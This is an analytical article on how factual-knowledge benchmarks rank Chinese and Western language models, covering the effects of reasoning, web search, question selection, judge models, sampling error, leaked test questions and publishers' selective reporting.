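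Reasoning can help a model recall facts it already has, though it does not give the model new ones. *BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon et al., 2025) contains 289 Chinese questions that combine several clues. One asks for a television drama in which the second female lead began her career in 1993, the first female lead is married to a man from Huzhou, and the male lead appeared on the Spring Festival Gala six years later. The answer is *Love of Parents*. A model that answers immediately has to get from these clues to the title in one step, whereas one that reasons can first list well-known dramas, recall their casts and rule out those that do not fit. Each name it writes down also cues further facts, much as the title of a Wikipedia article helped Gemini recall facts across languages in ECLeKTic.

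Zhou and colleagues tested many models on these questions without web search:

| Developer | Without reasoning (% correct) | With reasoning (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B: 8.0 | Qwen3-235B: 13.2 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3: 8.7 | DeepSeek-R1: 23.2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 6.2 | o1: 29.1 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 6.9 | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 27.3 |

Only the Qwen scores come from the same model with reasoning switched on and off, so they are the best guide to the effect of reasoning. The other pairs show much larger gains, but part of those gains may come from differences in training and, for Google's models, probably in size.

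Most Chinese SimpleQA questions offer fewer clues. Yancheng He and colleagues tested how much extra attempts could help by asking models the same 50 questions 100 times each and taking the best answer. Accuracy rose at first for every model, then levelled off, presumably because the models had never learned the remaining facts. A model can evidently miss a fact on one attempt and find it on another, although some of the rise may be lucky guessing. Alibaba's early reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview gained little from reasoning, with an F-score only 1.2 points above that of Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size.

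When a model lacks a fact, reasoning can lead it to a false answer. For example, it may choose a plausible drama and then generate false cast details that support the choice. On BrowseComp-ZH, DeepSeek-R1 answered more than three quarters of the questions incorrectly, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 59 points on average. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 82%. Zhou and colleagues had told the models to give a specific answer instead of declining, which partly explains the number of wrong answers. The gap was even larger for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, at 72 points, so reasoning was not the source of the overconfidence.

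A reasoning model can make fewer false statements by declining to answer some questions. On Chinese SimpleQA, OpenAI's o1-mini answered only slightly more questions correctly than GPT-4o mini (39.5% to 37.6%), but it gave far fewer wrong answers (39.9% to 61.5%) because it declined 20.6% of the questions, while GPT-4o mini declined 0.9%. It is unknown whether the same is true of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because DeepSeek publishes only the model's share of correct answers. If the model attempts more questions on "Max" than without reasoning, its correct and false answers could both have increased.

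These tests also grade only the final answer. A model can invent several facts before giving the correct answer, *Love of Parents*, and still receive full credit, so the scores may underestimate how many false statements a user would read in a long explanation.

### What happens when models can search

When a model can search the web, the benchmark tests its memory less and also tests whether it can pick out the right passage from the search results.

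He et al. tested models on Chinese SimpleQA with and without Google search. Without search, GPT-4o's F-score was 42.4 points higher than that of Qwen2.5-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. With search for both, the gap was 9.3 points. The small model's score more than tripled, and its gap with Qwen2.5-72B fell from 32.9 points to 6.9. Nearly every model with search beat GPT-4o without it. This fits HalluQA's ranking, in which four Chinese chatbots with search took the top places.

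The experiment probably makes search look more reliable than it is in everyday use, because the researchers had already removed questions with contradictory search results. That left questions that a search engine answers unusually well.

BrowseComp-ZH has the opposite bias. Its ten question writers tried three combinations of keywords on each of Baidu, Bing and Google and rewrote any question whose answer appeared on a first page of results. They then dropped those that a colleague could solve within ten minutes. In April 2025, search products scored as follows:

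| Product and mode | Developer | Group | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research | OpenAI | Western | 42.9 |
| Doubao, Deep Search | ByteDance | Chinese | 26.0 |
| Perplexity, Research | Perplexity | Western | 22.6 |
| Doubao, standard | ByteDance | Chinese | 18.7 |
| Grok 3, Research | xAI | Western | 12.9 |
| Yuanbao | Tencent | Chinese | 12.2 |
| Kimi, Deep Think | Moonshot AI | Chinese | 8.0 |
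| DeepSeek, Deep Think | DeepSeek | Chinese | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek, standard | DeepSeek | Chinese | 4.8 |

With 289 questions, scores near 25% have a margin of error of about five points. OpenAI's lead is secure, but Doubao and Perplexity are too close to rank reliably.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this ranking to the number of searches, and familiarity with the Chinese web evidently did not decide it. Deep Research, Doubao and Perplexity searched repeatedly and used earlier results to plan the next search, while Kimi, Yuanbao and DeepSeek searched only once. A single search is of little use for the question about the television drama, because no one page is likely to contain all the clues. A product has to find possible titles first and then look up each cast.

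DeepSeek-R1 scored 23.2% without search but only 7.6% with it. Zhou and colleagues suspect that unreliable search results displaced better answers from the model's own memory. That is plausible, but some of the drop may come from other differences between the two tests. The researchers told the model without search to answer from its own knowledge and not to decline, but they didn't give these instructions to the chatbot with search. They had also rewritten questions that GPT-4o and DeepSeek could both solve easily with search.

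All of these products are now out of date, and DeepSeek has since changed how its chatbot searches. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the mode without reasoning still uses the simpler method, reading search results and then answering, while the reasoning mode can search and open pages repeatedly, taking about 16 steps per question. In the company's own comparison on 364 factual questions, repeated search gave the better answer in 58% of cases and the simpler method in 21%, with the rest tied. Repeated search required the model to read only moderately more text, about 13,600 tokens per question instead of 10,500.

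Newer results in English suggest that search can also narrow the gap between Chinese and Western models. On BrowseComp, the English test on which BrowseComp-ZH is modeled, the six models in DeepSeek's April 2026 comparison score between 79.3% and 85.9%. The Western models lead by an average of 2.1 points, compared with 11.4 on SimpleQA Verified, which all six took without search. The questions differ, and BrowseComp also tests planning, so search is not the only possible reason for the smaller gap. DeepSeek does not report the same comparison for BrowseComp-ZH.

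A ranking on Chinese SimpleQA is therefore a poor guide for people whose chatbot searches the web. If the answer is on a page that is easy to find, most current models should be able to read it, so it matters much less that Western models have less Chinese training text. When the answer is scattered across Baidu Baike, the question-and-answer site Zhihu and government websites, a mode that searches several times is the better choice, whatever the developer's country. DeepSeek-R1's result is a reason to open the cited page as well, since a chatbot that searches the web can still repeat a bad source.

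## How far question selection, grading and leaked questions distort the ranking

Chinese SimpleQA discarded questions that a few chosen models could all answer, to make the benchmark harder, and this may have lowered those models' scores by about three points. Using a different judge model can change a score by more than ten points. Neither effect clearly favours Chinese or Western models as a group, but both are larger than many of the gaps between neighbouring models. Leaked questions may distort the newer rankings more. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B gained 23.5 points on Chinese SimpleQA and 42.1 on the English SimpleQA in a single update, and some evidence suggests that its training data included the English questions.

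### Removing the easy questions

Chinese SimpleQA dropped about 3,690 of its 10,000 candidate questions because GPT-4o, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and GLM-4-Plus all answered them correctly. Any other model would probably have missed a few of the dropped questions, so it lost fewer correct answers than these four did.

Suppose that an outside model and one of the four know equally many of the 10,000 answers. If D is the number of dropped questions, K the number kept and q the share of dropped questions that the outside model knows, its lead on the kept questions is

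$$\text{lead} = (1 - q) \times \frac{D}{K}$$

If q is 95%, the lead is 0.05 × 3,690 / 6,310, or 2.9 points. The 95% is an assumption, because nobody has published other models' results on the dropped questions. At 98% the lead would be 1.2 points, and at 90% almost 6. According to the later version of the paper, the easy questions were removed after the automatic checks, when only 7,160 candidates were left. If so, a q of 95% would give a lead of 5.3 points.

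o1-preview and Doubao-pro-32k were outside the group, while GPT-4o and GLM-4-Plus were in it. Subtracting 2.9 points from the first two leaves o1-preview at 60.9%, GPT-4o at 59.3%, Doubao at 59.0% and GLM-4-Plus at 58.7%. o1-preview still leads, but GPT-4o overtakes Doubao. The correction may be too large for o1-preview, which comes from the same developer as GPT-4o and probably knew nearly all the questions that GPT-4o did.

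The correction lowers one Western and one Chinese model, so the average gap between these two Western and two Chinese models stays the same. The correction also matters less for the 2026 rankings, because none of the newer models was in the group, and a model that answers 80% of the hard questions correctly should get almost all of the easy ones right.

The English test is less balanced. According to Epoch AI's page on *SimpleQA Verified* (2026), the original questions had to be difficult for GPT-4, and some also for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all of which are Western models. If their successors have some of the same gaps, the test slightly understates how well Western models do in English, which makes the home-language advantage of Chinese models look smaller than it is.

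Question format can also change the ranking. He et al. took about 300 questions from C-Eval, a collection of Chinese exam questions, and asked them with and without answer options. Qwen2.5-7B scored higher than Qwen2.5-14B with options (75.2% against 73.4%) but lower without them (54.4% against 63.1%). Multiple-choice results, including those on Chinese culture, may therefore hide differences in what models can recall unaided.

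### Which differences could be due to chance

Even a perfectly fair set of questions is only a sample of those that the researchers could have asked. For a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$m = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 60% on all 3,000 Chinese SimpleQA questions has a 95% margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. For scores near 50%, the margin is about 5.5 points on the 323 Chinese Culture questions and 10 points on the 95 graded answers to KoLasSimpleQA's Chinese local questions.

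The difference between two models has a larger margin because chance affects both scores:

$$m_{\text{difference}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

| Comparison | Questions | Lead (points) | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview over Doubao-pro-32k | 3,000 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Doubao-pro-32k over GPT-4o | 3,000 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| o1-preview over GPT-4o | 3,000 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro over DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3,000 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
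| DeepSeek-V4-Pro over GPT-5.4 | 3,000 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| Doubao-pro-32k over o1-preview, Chinese Culture (F-score) | 323 | 16.1 | about 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 over GPT-4o, Chinese local facts | 95 | 30.5 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 over GPT-4o, Chinese local facts | 95 | 12.6 | 12.6 |

The leads on Chinese culture and local facts are too large for question selection, grading or leaked questions to explain, but these distortions could have changed which model ranked first in 2024 and in 2026. Doubao's lead over GPT-4o is slightly larger than the margin of error, but the removal of easy questions could account for all of it.

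These margins are somewhat too wide because the formula treats the two scores as independent, although both models answered the same questions. Two models usually miss many of the same questions, which makes the estimated difference between their scores more precise than the formula assumes. o1-preview's lead over Doubao would be statistically significant if exactly one of the two was right on fewer than about 28% of the questions. That share would be about 47% if their answers were unrelated. Chinese SimpleQA does not report the actual share, so the lead could be real.

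Many published comparisons ignore sampling error. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 158 benchmarks and warns that small gaps between top models are often noise. It ranks the English SimpleQA third, partly because about 93% of model pairs differ by more than 2% of the range of scores. But if scores range over 70 points, that threshold is only 1.4 points, which is less than the margin of error for comparing two average models on the full test.

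### The judge and the instructions

To check their judge, He and colleagues had four Qwen models grade answers from six models that GPT-4o had also graded. These are the F-scores of four of the six:

| Judge | GPT-4o | Qwen-Max | Yi-Large | Baichuan3-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.7 | 57.4 | 51.5 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.9 | 55.4 | 50.4 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.9 | 49.3 | 46.8 | 43.6 |
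| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.1 | 61.5 | 56.5 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63.6 | 60.6 | 55.7 | 51.5 |

The first row comes from the paper's main results because the chart of judges seems to show GPT-4o's grades as shares of correct answers rather than F-scores.

All five judges put the models in the same order, which He and colleagues take as proof that their method is robust. However, they deliberately chose models of different strength, so the agreement is weak evidence that judges would rank models two points apart in the same order. GPT-4o's lead over Qwen-Max varies from 2.3 to 6.6 points depending on the judge, and Qwen-Max's score varies by 12.2 points. If a company grades its own model with one judge and copies its rivals' scores from a publication that used another, the comparison may mean very little.

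The judge models show no sign of favouring models from their own family. GPT-4o's lead over Qwen-Max is smallest when GPT-4o is the judge and larger with every Qwen judge. A comparison of only two models can't rule out such a bias in general.

Developers do not all use the same judge. StepFun uses an open model from OpenAI instead of GPT-4o, and Qwen's model card for the Qwen3-235B update names no judge for either SimpleQA test. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) warns that small changes in a judge's set-up can shift scores by as much as the improvements developers report. It recommends grading the same answers with several versions of the judge's instructions and publishing the spread of scores.

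The instructions given to a model also affect its score. On Chinese SimpleQA, Qwen-Max scored 57.4 with the standard instructions, 59.1 when He and colleagues told it to recall relevant knowledge first, and 55.1 when they told it to reason step by step. Step-by-step instructions are therefore unlikely to explain the higher scores in MiniMax's comparison, and a different judge is a more plausible explanation.

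On the English test, instructions can have a far larger effect. When Epoch AI gave models only the question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer 64% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models that the test was a guessing game with no penalty for errors, and the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. DeepSeek's April 2026 comparison counts only correct answers, so some of Gemini's large English lead over Claude Opus 4.6 may come from Claude declining more questions.

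Even a perfect judge will mark a right answer wrong if the reference answer is faulty. One sample question in the Chinese SimpleQA paper asks who devised the "Heng method" in Chinese medicine, and the printed answer is "Yan De". The physician's name was Yan Dexin, so the answer is missing the last character, at least in the paper. Such errors cannot be very common, since ERNIE 5.0 matched 90.1% of the reference answers before post-training, unless it matched faulty answers because the answer key was in its training data.

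### Qwen3-235B's sudden rise

Anyone can download the questions and answers of both SimpleQA tests. If these enter a model's training data, deliberately or by accident, the model can recall the answer key instead of the fact. Rewording familiar questions, as He and colleagues did, could not protect the test after its release.

The Qwen team released Qwen3-235B in April 2025 and an updated version on 21 July, "without much fanfare", as Willison wrote in *Qwen/Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507* (2025). Qwen published these scores for models running without extended reasoning:

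| Model | SimpleQA (%) | Chinese SimpleQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, April 2025 | 12.2 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, July 2025 | 54.3 | 84.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 31.0 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 27.2 | 71.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22.8 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 40.3 | 60.2 |

Qwen3-235B rose from last place to first in English and from fifth to first in Chinese in three months, with no change in size. Nine months later, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has almost seven times as many parameters, scored only 75.8% in Chinese without reasoning. It scored 45.0% in English on the cleaned version of the test.

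Qwen attributes the gains to much better coverage of little-known facts in several languages. This is possible, since both tests draw heavily on facts in encyclopaedias, and a developer could legitimately train a model on many rewordings of encyclopaedia articles. The April version may also have declined many questions that the July version attempted, although Qwen does not publish the figures. The update improved results on most other tests too, including a rise from 62.9 to 77.5 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

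But scores on other knowledge tests rose much less. On INCLUDE, which tests knowledge in many languages, the score rose from 75.6 to 79.5, still below GPT-4o's 82.1. INCLUDE leaves less room for improvement, but a huge gain in knowledge of little-known facts across languages should have raised the score more. One possible explanation, between honest learning and a leak, is that Qwen trained the model on many similar questions without using the test itself.

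Tu and colleagues looked for memorized questions directly. They showed models the first part of each English SimpleQA question and checked whether the models could complete it word for word:

| Model | Completed the last 20% (% of questions) | Completed the last 40% (% of questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, July 2025 | 38.3 | 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 23.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 | 19.9 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 19.6 | 3.0 |
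| Qwen3-14B | 19.4 | 2.3 |

Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 came out before OpenAI published SimpleQA, so their results show how often a model can guess the ending of a question it hasn't seen. Qwen3-235B scored 38.3%, too far above them for chance to be a plausible explanation. The percentages fit a sample of 433 questions, which would put the margin of error for that score at less than five points. Training on more encyclopaedia articles is also an unlikely explanation, because it would teach a model the answers but hardly the exact wording of the questions.

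Tu and colleagues, however, see no consistent advantage for Qwen models on SimpleQA and use it as a clean contrast to older maths tests, where they do find signs of memorization. Their conclusion fits the smaller models but not the 235B model, whose size the paper misprints as 23B. Size may partly explain this exception, since larger models generally memorize more and the others in the comparison have at most 32 billion parameters. Among the Qwen3 models, though, going from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters raised the first figure by only nine points, while going from 30 to 235 billion doubled it.

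Tu and colleagues did not test the April version. If it completed about 20% of the questions, the July update must have added the wording, but if it completed 38%, size would be the better explanation. They also did not run the test on Chinese SimpleQA, so the suspicion about the Chinese score rests on the parallel rise.

Epoch AI also suspects that a related model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct, saw SimpleQA Verified questions in training.

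Leaked questions can make the home-language advantage look larger or smaller than it is. By Qwen's figures, its model's advantage over GPT-4o fell from 28.7 points in the April version to 10.1 in the July version, because the model's English score rose more than its Chinese score. The July figure would be too low if leaked English questions caused part of the English rise, and too high if leaked Chinese questions raised the Chinese score.

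### Leaks in other models

Leaks also affect models other than Qwen. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports signs of memorization in six leading models on MMLU, an English exam-style test. On average, its checks flagged 72.5% of the sampled questions. Accuracy in law and ethics fell by 20 points when questions referred to their subject only indirectly.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides more direct evidence of leaked questions in four pretrained Chinese models. The researchers let each model keep writing after it answered a test question and checked whether it produced other questions from the same test and their answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, in one case including the misspelling "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 9%.

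The researchers then counted every leaked question as wrong and recalculated the average over 20 tests:

| Pretrained model | Original average | Average without credit for leaked questions |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

Correcting for leaked questions moved ERNIE from first to last. The correction is deliberately harsh, since a model may have known the answer without the leak, but it shows that leaks can reverse a ranking.

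The 20 tests include neither version of SimpleQA. The most similar one is TriviaQA, a set of English trivia questions, and none of the four models reproduced more than 0.3% of it. A heavy leak of programming problems is therefore weak evidence of a leak of factual questions, even for ERNIE. The study tested no Western models, so it cannot show whether Chinese developers have a bigger problem with leaks than Western ones.

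### Who publishes the rankings

Most of these rankings come from companies that also sell models. How well their own models do depends on the occasion:

| Publisher | Occasion | Publisher's best model | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Release of Chinese SimpleQA, 2024 | 5th of 41 | o1-preview |
| Alibaba and a Chinese research academy | Release of Chinese SafetyQA, 2024 | 2nd of 38 | o1-preview |
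| Alibaba | Release of ChineseSimpleVQA, 2025 (knowledge questions) | 8th of 35 | o1-preview |
| DeepSeek | Launch of DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | 1st | DeepSeek-V3 |
| MiniMax | Launch of MiniMax-Text-01, 2025 | 1st of 8 | MiniMax-Text-01 |
| Alibaba | Update of Qwen3-235B, 2025 | 1st of 6 | Qwen3-235B |
| Baidu | Launch of ERNIE 5.0, 2026 | 1st | ERNIE 5.0 |
| DeepSeek | Launch of DeepSeek-V4, 2026 | 2nd of 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |

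Alibaba's models did not come first on any of the three tests its researchers released. All five launch comparisons use Chinese SimpleQA, and the launching company's own model came first in four of them. Companies tend to launch a model when it beats its rivals, and they can leave out a test on which it does badly, so these results do not prove that anyone manipulated the scores. Zhu and colleagues, some of whom work for Alibaba, list selective reporting as a reason to distrust published scores. In their data, only 27 of 117 models have a published score on the English SimpleQA.

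Some launch results also go against the publisher's interests. In StepFun's comparison, its own pretrained model scores more than 14 points below Kimi K2 in Chinese. DeepSeek leads the LLM Stats ranking for Alibaba's test. Western publishers have the same interests, and their results are just as mixed. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has a large lead on SimpleQA Verified, which Google's researchers compiled, but the scores come from DeepSeek, a competitor. On MultiLoKo, a test by two Meta researchers, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B finished behind GPT-4o.
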